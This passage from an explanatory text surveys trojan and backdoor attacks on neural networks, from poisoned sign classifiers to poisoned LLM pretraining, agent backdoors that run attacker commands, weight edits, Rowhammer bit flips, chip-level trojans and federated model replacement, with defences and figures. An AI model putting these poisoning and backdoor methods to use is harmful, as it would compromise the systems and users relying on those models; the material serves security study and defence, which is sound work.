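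The sticker had much less effect than before, but it still lowered accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2.5 in the network without the trojan. The customer had kept the layers containing the neurons that detect the sticker. Those neurons stay inactive on clean Swedish signs, so retraining would have changed the new weights attached to them very little, much as clean images give the corner weight no gradient.

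An attacker could strengthen the effect before handing over the network. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, and the retrained Swedish network then classified 68.3% of clean signs and 45.1% of stickered signs correctly. With a factor of 100, it classified 59.4% and 30.8% correctly. Strengthening the trojan therefore also reduces clean accuracy, and a careful customer would probably reject the network at the higher factor.

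### Why ordinary testing misses a trojan

A validation test checks the accuracy condition, which the attacker has designed the network to meet. It doesn't test the trigger condition unless some of the test images carry the trigger. Every untampered digit has a dark bottom right corner, so a customer could test the trojaned network on any number of them and measure the same accuracy as for a network without a trojan.

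Testing more images of the same kind doesn't help, because the customer needs an image that contains the trigger and doesn't know what the trigger is. A customer who suspected a single bright pixel could try all 784 positions in a digit image, but the trigger could instead be a flower or a yellow square. High accuracy on clean images doesn't rule out a trojan either, since several of the trojaned networks described above scored better on them than their untampered counterparts. Methods for detecting trojans therefore have to measure something other than accuracy on ordinary inputs.

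According to *Backdoor Learning*, almost all later poisoning attacks on image classifiers built on this method. Some used faint or natural-looking triggers, such as reflections, and others kept the correct labels on the poisoned images to avoid a noticeable mismatch. The trigger at inference no longer has to match the one in training. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poisoned classifiers with one trigger and then set off the behaviour with related triggers that were not in the training data.

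### Poisoned documents in language models

A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. An outsider can publish text online that may end up in that collection. Earlier work assumed the outsider would need to supply a fixed share of the collection, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge number of documents for a large model.

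*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, with three runs of each configuration, including some with half or double the usual amount of text.

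The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured how much the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text rose after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as visible damage, and every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended with a rise above 200. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

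The result also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples in which it complied when a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

We might expect something like this from the corner weight example, because clean images produce no gradient for that weight, so adding more of them does not undo the poisoning. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary text affects every weight in a language model at least slightly. When Souly and colleagues planted a different trojan, which switched the model from English to German, and then continued training on clean text only, the attack slowly weakened. The theory of Seddik and Seddik also fits only in part.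 It predicts that attackers must strengthen the trigger as the poisoned share falls, though by less than linear models suggest, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger throughout.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their trojans would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the trojaned model download and run a program from the attacker's website.

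The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave the models 32 attempts at each request and, generously, counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the malicious command. After all the clean training, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to insert into something the model reads, the success rate was only 10.5% for the largest model. On requests without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

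The benchmark scores did not reveal the trojan. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

Here, a 0.1% share was a much larger number of documents, about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the success rate of the rare-string trigger fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, in single runs. A few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, but nobody has shown that so few can plant a behaviour like this one through pretraining and have it last.

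### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken a trojan. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such data can make a trojan work.

One of their experiments closely resembles the digit experiment of 2017. They trained a small network on correctly labelled digits and then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7. The fine-tuning data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without that patch. They then tested whether the patch would turn these other digits into 7s, although no poisoned image had shown them. It did so for only 9.8% of them. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3% of the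 test digits 7. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the type of clean data mattered more than the amount.

The small classifier shows why this can happen. After one training step on a stamped stop sign, the ordinary pixels accounted for about 96% of the fall in that image's score and the corner for only 4%. From stamped images alone, the network mostly learns that stop signs are speed-limit signs. An unstamped stop sign with its correct label contradicts this, and the corner is then the only difference between the two images. Clean images of the digits 0 to 4 likewise teach the network that those shapes are not 7s.

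Clarke and colleagues found the effect in language models too, using poisoned data that a reader could not recognize as poisoned. They told a model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German, and longer training did not change this. Using 100,000 poisoned lists alone gave at most 4% German answers. But when the researchers combined the 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or none, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and everyone else's in English.

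They explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task (continuing lists) and one for the trigger (the name). The share of the trait that shows up when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger, since a name is a small part of a prompt. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to about 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, so that q = 0, it stays at 0.03. The experiment agreed: when the researchers replaced the clean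 lists with general instructions, the model gave no German answers.

This doesn't contradict the fine-tuning result of Souly and colleagues, who always included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one. Their model therefore had the necessary contrast from the start, and they varied only the unrelated examples. Both studies also found a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues' model learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, and began to respond to the name at about 500.

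The effect has limits. A second model, with 4 billion weights, learned the German trojan without any clean data once it was trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists. The regression model does not explain this result. Apart from the digit network, the experiments cover only the fine-tuning of two small language models.

A harmful batch of training data can look harmless when tested alone. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When such examples made up only a fifth of a training set of the same size, and the rest were the model's own honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%.

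## When the attacker acts

Poisoned examples enter a network through training, which fits the usual way of telling the two attacks apart: by timing. Written out as an argument, the claim is:

1. A trojan attacker acts during training.
2. An adversarial attacker acts at inference.
3. Training ends before inference begins, and each attacker acts in only one of them.
4. So the time at which an attacker acts shows which attack it is.

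Most research on trojans once studied attackers who act during training. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* that researchers had so far studied backdoor injection only in the initial training phase. But a 2018 paper had already described a trojan attacker who acts after training.

### A trojan in a finished network

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, describes a hypothetical company that publishes a network for self-driving cars. Someone downloads the network, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. This attacker can read and change the trained weights but has no training data and no part in the original training. The assumption is realistic because companies that publish a network often keep its training data private.

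The attack has three steps:

1. Make a trigger. The attacker picks a region of the input, such as a logo-shaped patch, and a neuron (a single unit inside the network) that depends strongly on that region. A search then finds the pixel values that push the neuron as high as possible.
2. Make substitute training data. For each label, the attacker searches for an input to which the network gives that label with high confidence. The resulting images usually look nothing like the real people or objects, but they do the same job in training.
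3. Retrain the later layers. Each substitute input appears twice, once without the trigger and with its own label, and once with the trigger and the attacker's label.

The first two steps follow the gradient with respect to the input, as an adversarial attack does, and only the retraining changes the network's weights.

Liu and colleagues first tried simpler methods. When they retrained a face-recognition network on public photographs carrying the trigger, without any substitute data, the trigger worked on only 36% of the network's original images. Using an arbitrary logo as the trigger also worked poorly, because the logo affected many neurons slightly and none strongly. The retraining had to change so many weights that the network's answers on ordinary inputs got worse. By contrast, the computed trigger for the face network raised the chosen neuron's value from 0 to 107.

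They attacked five networks, four of which were classifiers:

| Task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success on original data with trigger | Success on other data with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising speech | 99.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimating age from a face | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging the attitude of a sentence | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

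Across these four networks, Liu and colleagues report that test error rose by an average of 2.35 points and that the attack had a success rate of 96.58% on original data with the trigger. The fifth network steered a car in a simulator, so they measured its steering error instead. The error stayed at 0.018 on the normal road. When a billboard with the trigger was in sight, it rose to 0.393 and the simulated car ran off the track.

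The researchers ran the whole attack on a laptop. It took between two and seven hours for four of the networks. The face network took more than three and a half days, mostly because the attacker needs substitute data for each of the network's more than 2,600 labels. That is longer than the one day the paper quotes, but still short compared with the weeks or months that training such networks usually takes.

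The trojan could also survive further training. When the researchers retrained the last two layers of the age network to recognise gender, it classified 76.2% of ordinary images correctly but only 56.0% of images with the trigger. An untampered network scored 76.7% and 74.8%. Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern when they moved their trojaned network from American to Swedish signs.

If retraining counts as training, then "during training" covers any time someone adjusts the weights, and the usual claim that Trojan attacks happen during training no longer identifies a stage in the model's development. Some attackers also insert Trojans without any training.

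### Editing the stored weights

Garg and colleagues also started from a finished network, but they limited how far each weight could move. With θ for the original weights, θ′ for the altered ones and t for the attacker's label, their problem is:

choose θ′ to minimise L(θ′, x + trigger, t) + λ × L(θ′, x, f(x; θ)), with every weight within ε of its original value

The first term makes the trigger work, the second keeps the other answers unchanged, and λ sets the balance between them. This is projected gradient descent applied to the weights instead of the pixels. In a small network that classified film reviews, an ε of 0.01 kept every change below 0.33% of the largest weight's magnitude. The trigger then worked 92.5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 75.8%. With ε = 0.1, the trigger always worked and clean accuracy was 78.9%.

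Unlike the 2018 attacker, this attacker has the original training data. The attacker also needs a way to get the altered weights to users, either by posting a copy on an imitation website or breaking into the server that hosts the original.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors into trained networks without any further training. They looked for neurons that the network hardly uses, then edited weights directly so that the trigger activated those neurons and the neurons raised the score of the attacker's label. About 100 sample inputs were enough to choose the neurons. Across four datasets and four architectures, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Setting the small classifier's corner weight to −5 created a trojan of this kind.

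*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) shows that such an edit needs few neurons in a large language model. Its method, Lazarus, targets models that work as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands on a computer. It changes neurons that barely affect the model's normal predictions, all in one layer. When the trigger is present, each edited neuron pushes the model towards one token of a fixed command, so a longer command needs more neurons.

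In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer and needed only 23 recorded sessions to set the new values. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those that did not. The attack was less successful on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 recorded sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. These rates were measured on recorded sessions. When the researchers tried one edit on an agent format it had not been fitted to, the model produced the exact command only 40% of the time.

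A Lazarus attacker needs write access to the checkpoint before the operator deploys it, but no control over the agent's software or instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible routes, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, found the central idea in February 2026.

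### Changing the weights in memory

Loading a checkpoint copies the weights into the memory of the machine that runs the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who overwrites some of these weights in memory while the system is running, leaving the file on disk unchanged. The attacker must be able to run code on the victim's machine, with administrator rights if necessary, and must have worked out the replacement weights beforehand from another copy of the system.

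The main technical difficulty is size, because sending megabytes of new weights to the machine could alert intrusion detection software. The researchers therefore looked for the few weights that mattered most. They report that a few small patches were enough in several networks, including an image classifier and a detector of malicious PDF files.

An attacker with administrator rights could do a lot of damage without altering the neural network. Costales and colleagues argue that a trojan is still attractive because it is hard to interpret. Investigators who find malicious code can eventually work out what it does, but they may never learn what a few changed weights are for.

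Other attackers need fewer rights because they exploit Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. These chips store bits as electric charge. A program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some bits flip, even if those rows belong to another program.

Flipping one bit can make the small classifier misread a sign. Suppose the computer stores each weight as a standard 32-bit floating-point number. The corner weight of 0 is then 32 zero bits, and flipping the second one turns it into 2.0. A speed-limit sign that scored −0.6 would score 1.4 with the corner pixel lit, so the classifier would call it a stop sign. Flipping the first bit as well changes the weight to −2.0, and a lit corner then lowers a stop sign's score from 0.6 to −1.4.

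One flip does less damage when weights are stored as 8-bit integers. If the scale is set so that the largest value is 0.1, the worst single flip changes the corner weight from 0 to about −0.1, which lowers the stop sign's score only to 0.5. This probably helps explain why published attacks need such different numbers of flips. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two early attacks on 8-bit networks needed 84 and 12 flips in a small image classifier, while a later attack on 32-bit networks needed only one.

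Those early attacks were designed as if the attacker could flip any bit. In practice only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ from chip to chip. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reported the first Rowhammer trojan carried out from start to finish on real hardware. Roy and colleagues instead measured which bits flip on a given chip and designed the trojan around them, including the flips that earlier attackers had treated as accidents. On three memory chips the trojan worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was above 83%. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares a machine with the victim, knows the model's weights and has had time to test the memory.

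*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended this to computers in which the main processor and the graphics processor share memory. The attacker flips the bits after the computer loads the weights and before it processes the first input. Across three networks, each in a 32-bit and an 8-bit version, the trojan worked 88.9% of the time on average and clean accuracy averaged 86.3%. The researchers assume that the attacker can pause the victim's program, which operating systems normally allow only the program's owner or an administrator to do. They tested one machine, with a processor several generations old.

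Researchers call these "inference-time" backdoor attacks, which directly contradicts the idea that trojans belong to training.

### Splitting the trojan between model and chip

An attacker who builds the hardware can put part of the trojan in the chip instead of the model. In *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they give unusually high values when the trigger is present. These changes alone do not alter the model's answer. When a small circuit in the chip detects the high values, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's label.

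This attacker works at the company that designs or manufactures a custom chip, and must know the model's weights. The victim may have downloaded a doctored model and sent it to the manufacturer, or may have trained a clean model that the manufacturer then altered. In both cases the trojan is complete only when the model runs on the chip.

According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version worked on every image with the trigger when used on image classifiers. Without the malicious circuits, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of these images. The circuits increased the chip's area by at most about 0.1%. They could also count inferences and respond to the trigger only after a set number, so a car's network, for example, would start to fail only after a certain mileage. Amgain and colleagues note that there are no widespread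 reports of such attacks on deep-learning chips, and they exclude general-purpose processors from their threat model.

### Trojans that the user activates

Some trojans have no effect until the user adapts the model to a new task. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, a form of adaptation in which the user keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every image. The pattern lets a model trained on one set of labels sort images into a different set.

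The attacker here is the company or person who supplies the model. Before releasing it, they repeatedly learn a border of their own and then train the model to respond to the trigger when that border is present. The trojan still works when the user later adapts the model by learning a different border. In one test, the attack success rate was 98.66% after adaptation. Before adaptation it was 0.10%, the same as for an untampered model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The supplier needs images similar to the user's, and the user must choose this form of adaptation and follow the supplier's rule for matching old labels to new ones.

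Ordinary fine-tuning can activate a trojan too. In 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, simulated the user's fine-tuning while they were planting the trojan. With ft(θ) for the weights after that simulated fine-tuning, their attacker chooses θ and a trigger so that:

- the network with weights ft(θ) gives the attacker's label to images with the trigger and the correct label to others
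- the network with weights θ gives nearly the same answers as an untampered one

They used public images for the simulation and then fine-tuned the model on five other datasets. On all five, the success rate rose from below 1% before fine-tuning to above 99% afterwards. Fine-tuning on clean data is a common defence against trojans, but here it completes the attack. By contrast, it reduced the success rate of a trojan planted in the style of Gu and colleagues from above 90% to between 4% and 64%.

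The attack in *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) needs no trigger in the input. It alters small language models so that they behave normally until a user fine-tunes them, after which the planted behaviour appears in response to ordinary requests. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the share of one model's answers that contained an advertising phrase from 0.3% to 65.3%. The same fine-tuning raised another model's compliance with harmful requests from 3.1% to 94.7%, compared with 24.2% for the untampered version after fine-tuning. The attacker did not know which data the user would choose, and the results depended on it. Fine-tuning on general instructions left the advertising rate at 0.6%.

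The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses quantization, in which a user stores the weights with less precision so that the model can run on a smaller computer. According to the survey, researchers have tested the attack of Gloaguen and colleagues only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

### What remains of the timing claim

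A trojan attacker can therefore act at any stage before the triggering input arrives. The change must be in place by then because a network computes its answer from its current weights. HAMLOCK's circuits intervene during inference, but the manufacturer built them much earlier.

The trigger must also reach the network at inference, so a trojan attack involves two separate times. The attacker need not be present for the second. Zeng and colleagues use ordinary text as a trigger, such as the date 1 January 2027, which can appear on the screen without anyone putting it there. By contrast, Gloaguen and colleagues' attack needs no trigger in the input once the user has fine-tuned the model. Whether it counts as a trojan depends on the definition, because the fine-tuning sets off planted behaviour as a trigger would, but afterwards the model no longer handles ordinary inputs normally.

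An adversarial attacker delivers the altered input at inference but may have computed it long before. A universal pattern can be ready before the attacker has seen the image it will change. The attacker may not even need the final network, since an input altered to fool one network can also fool another. Trojan attackers also deliver something at inference, so acting at that stage does not show which attack is under way.

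### The order of moves

The order in which attacker and defender act explains more than the stage does:

- Adversarial attack: the developer fixes the weights, the attacker searches for an input, and the network answers.
- Trojan attack: the attacker plants the trojan, the defender may test or retrain the network, the trigger arrives, and the network answers.

An adversarial attacker can usually study the defence before choosing an input, as Nasr and colleagues did, and can search again if the developer retrains the network. An attacker who prepares the input early, like the maker of a printed sticker, loses this advantage and has to hope the pattern will transfer.

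A trojan attacker who releases a doctored checkpoint cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. The defender can then run new tests on them, including tests invented after the attacker altered the model. Users who don't suspect a trojan may also change the weights. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) simulates this with several rounds of fine-tuning that the attacker does not control and cannot predict.

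The trojan attacker has the advantage of knowing the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user. A defender who tests only the model's behaviour has to guess that phrase. If the trigger could be any two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion possibilities. The defender also may not know what wrong behaviour to look for, or whether there is a trojan at all.

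Inspecting the weights avoids the guessing. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to build a detector that flagged 91.4% of checkpoints edited with Lazarus, without needing the originals, but also 9.7% of unedited ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand on a public repository had such an edit, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every real trojan it found. It could still help choose which checkpoints to examine more closely.

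An attacker can also prepare for existing defences. Hong and colleagues checked whether their altered filters survived pruning, a defence that removes seemingly unimportant weights, and chose other filters if they did not. They also adjusted the network to keep the trojan's neurons near zero on clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data barely changed the weights attached to them. They conclude that no defence against handcrafted trojans can be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can work around it. Their argument is weaker when the defence is newer than the trojan. Attacks that simulate fine-tuning also depend on predicting what the user will do, and the advertising result shows how badly that prediction can fail.

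Attackers who change the weights in memory avoid most of this uncertainty because the model has already been trained, tested and deployed. They can design the trojan for the exact weights in use, much as an adversarial attacker designs an input. Earlier tests of the checkpoint cannot detect the trojan because they were run before the weights changed. However, the trojan lasts only until the operator reloads the clean file from disk, after which the attacker has to start over.

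## What the attacker can change and what the attacker can see

An attacker who flips bits in a computer's memory has to know the weights as well as change them. Many attackers can do only one of the two. Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read every weight of the stop-sign classifier but change none of them. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add text to a language model's pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total. This attacker did not know the model's weights or architecture, the rest of the data, or the format in which the finished agent would receive its tasks.

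Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in 32 public formats, none of which was the agent's own. Others stated in ordinary prose what the trigger should lead to, and these worked at least as well for every model and trigger. The attack rarely succeeded right after pretraining. It began to work when the developer's clean training taught the model the agent's format, so the attacker didn't need to know that format.

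Control of the weights and knowledge of the weights are therefore independent, and all four combinations occur:

| | Cannot change the weights | Can change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot see the weights** | Black-box adversarial attack | Trojan planted through poisoned data |
| **Can see the weights** | White-box adversarial attack, such as the stop-sign stickers | Trojan edited into a checkpoint, such as Lazarus |

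The small classifier shows why a data poisoner doesn't need to see the model. Planting the trojan in the corner pixel requires knowing that real images have dark corners, which is a fact about the data.

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls adversarial attacks "passive" because the attacker cannot modify the model, and assumes that a backdoor attacker can. "White-box" instead describes what the attacker can see, and a white-box attacker may be unable to change anything in the model. The meaning of "white-box" also varies between papers. The survey *Backdoor Learning* calls a poisoning attack white-box if the attacker knows the training data, whether or not the attacker can see the model's weights. Liu and colleagues' attacker, who had the weights but no training data, would be "gray-box" under the definitions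 of Vassilev and colleagues.

Commercial services can also separate the two kinds of access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, so a customer can change the weights without seeing them. Rowhammer, a hardware weakness, can provide either kind of access. The attackers described earlier used it to change weights, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used it to recover weights.

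### NIST's six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model, such as an image classifier, might have:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or alter training examples | Trojans planted by data poisoning |
| Model control | Change the weights, or send changes to a shared model | Trojans planted by model poisoning |
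| Testing data control | Alter inputs once the model is in use | Adversarial attacks, and trojans whose trigger the attacker adds |
| Label limit | Alter training examples without choosing their labels | Clean-label trojans |
| Source code control | Change the training software or the libraries it uses | Trojans planted through the software |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the answers | Black-box adversarial attacks |

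"Label limit" is a restriction, because it takes away a power that other data poisoners have. The list leaves out reading the weights, since Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge separately. A white-box adversarial attacker therefore needs only one of the six capabilities, control of the testing data, and knowledge of the weights.

They also state that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the testing data. This conflicts with their entry for model control, which describes an attacker who generates a trigger and inserts it into the model without needing access to the developer's training data. They also write that an attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling the source code.

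The claim is more defensible if it covers only trojans planted through data, and it does follow a description of those. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Wu and colleagues use "backdoor attack" only for attacks through the training data or the training procedure and call later changes to the weights "weight attacks". But even for data poisoning, the part about testing data is wrong. In the most effective attack by Hu and colleagues, the trigger was a file path that the victim's own request contained, so the attacker controlled no input.

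Unlike NIST, *Backdoor Learning* lists inference as outside the backdoor attacker's control. The survey refers to the repeated queries that an adversarial attacker may need to compute an input, which a trojan attacker does not need because the trigger is already known. NIST refers to adding the trigger, which some trojan attackers must do themselves and others can leave to the victim.

### Control over the weights, from weak to strong

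**Documents on the public web.** A stranger who posts text online has the weakest control. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment on a web page is to reach a language model's training data. They posted nothing on live sites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most pretraining text, and replaced existing comments with their own in the stored copies. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

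P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The last factor is small because a page has to pass filters for form, language and quality in turn, and fewer than half of the pages pass each one. At an overall success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. Only 3.4% of those pages would accept a comment, so the attacker would post roughly 6,500 comments, which automated tools could do.

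That is probably optimistic for the attacker, because the figure of 250 comes from a trojan that produced gibberish. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

The attacker cannot decide which sites accept comments, which pages a crawler visits or what the developer filters out. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because the extracted text never included their content. An attacker has more control over a dataset that its publisher distributes as a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone can buy a domain on such a list and replace its content undetected, unless the publisher also provides cryptographic hashes.

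An attacker who gets text into the training data may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their trojan better. The studies planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so they don't settle whether size protects a model. The bias in Graf and colleagues' study also isn't a trojan in the strict sense, because it shows up in answers to any ordinary question about the companies.

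An attacker may be able to supply images but not their labels, because someone else labels them. The attacker can then use a clean-label attack, which adds the trigger to images that really belong to the target class. Every label is correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

This makes the trojan harder to plant. Suppose the attacker takes a speed-limit sign that the small classifier scores at −0.6, lights its corner pixel and leaves the label as "speed limit". The classifier gives the wrong label, "stop sign", a probability of about 0.35, so one training step of size 0.1 moves the corner weight from 0 to −0.035. The mislabelled stop sign moved it to −0.065. The change is smaller here because the ordinary pixels already support the correct label, so the classifier's error is smaller.

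Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for the trigger that would stand out most from the normal variation between images. Write δ for the pattern, α for its strength and Σ for the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how their pixels vary together. Their measure of how well the trigger separates altered images from clean ones is:

separation = (α² / 2) × δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

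This is large when δ points in a direction in which natural images vary little. The attacker has no images to calculate Σ from, so Yang and colleagues assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Under that assumption, the best pattern that changes brightness but not colour is a checkerboard of alternating lighter and darker single pixels.

The attacker can alter training images but cannot choose the labels, the architecture or the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, altering 20 training images (0.04% of the dataset) by at most 10 brightness steps out of 255 gave an attack success rate of 95.72%. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, altering 520 images by at most 16 steps gave a success rate of more than 83%. Those 520 images were 0.4% of the dataset but about 40% of one category, because each category has only about 1,300 images.

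**One participant's updates.** In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current weights to K participants. Each trains a copy on its own data and returns the change, Δᵢ, and the server adds the average change, scaled by a step size η:

θ ← θ + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

A malicious participant has full read access in any round it joins. It can also put any values in its own update, but averaging dilutes them. Suppose ten participants train the small classifier with η = 1, and the attacker wants a corner weight of −5. The nine honest participants return 0 for that weight because their images have dark corners. If the attacker returns −5, the average is −0.5, and a stop sign with a lit corner still scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the attacker returns −50, the corner weight becomes −5. According to *Beyond Corner Patches*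 (2026), a single participant can overwrite an entire shared model by scaling its update this way. Researchers call this attack model replacement.

An update that large is conspicuous, and the server may not use a plain average. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules for combining updates on CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. Ten participants took part in each round. Krum uses only the update closest to the others, the trimmed mean discards extreme values, and norm clipping limits the size of each update. The table gives attack success rates.

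| Server's rule | Unscaled updates over 300 rounds, fixed trigger | Unscaled updates over 300 rounds, optimised trigger | Scaled updates in one round, fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 100% | 0.0% |

Krum stopped the slow attack but not the sudden one, apparently because the scaled updates resembled each other and so looked typical. The trimmed mean did the reverse. The optimised trigger got past all four rules because the attackers could see the shared model and fit the trigger to it. It worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything.

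The attackers do not know the server's rule or what the other participants will send, and they cannot choose when to take part. With random selection, about a third of rounds would include no malicious participant. Some published attacks were tested without random selection. In one well-known attack, each attacker plants a different piece of the trigger, and the original researchers had all the attackers take part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues selected participants at random, the attack did worse than an ordinary fixed trigger. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a successful trojan from one participant in 200, but that participant took part every tenth round for 200 rounds, which a real attacker could not arrange.

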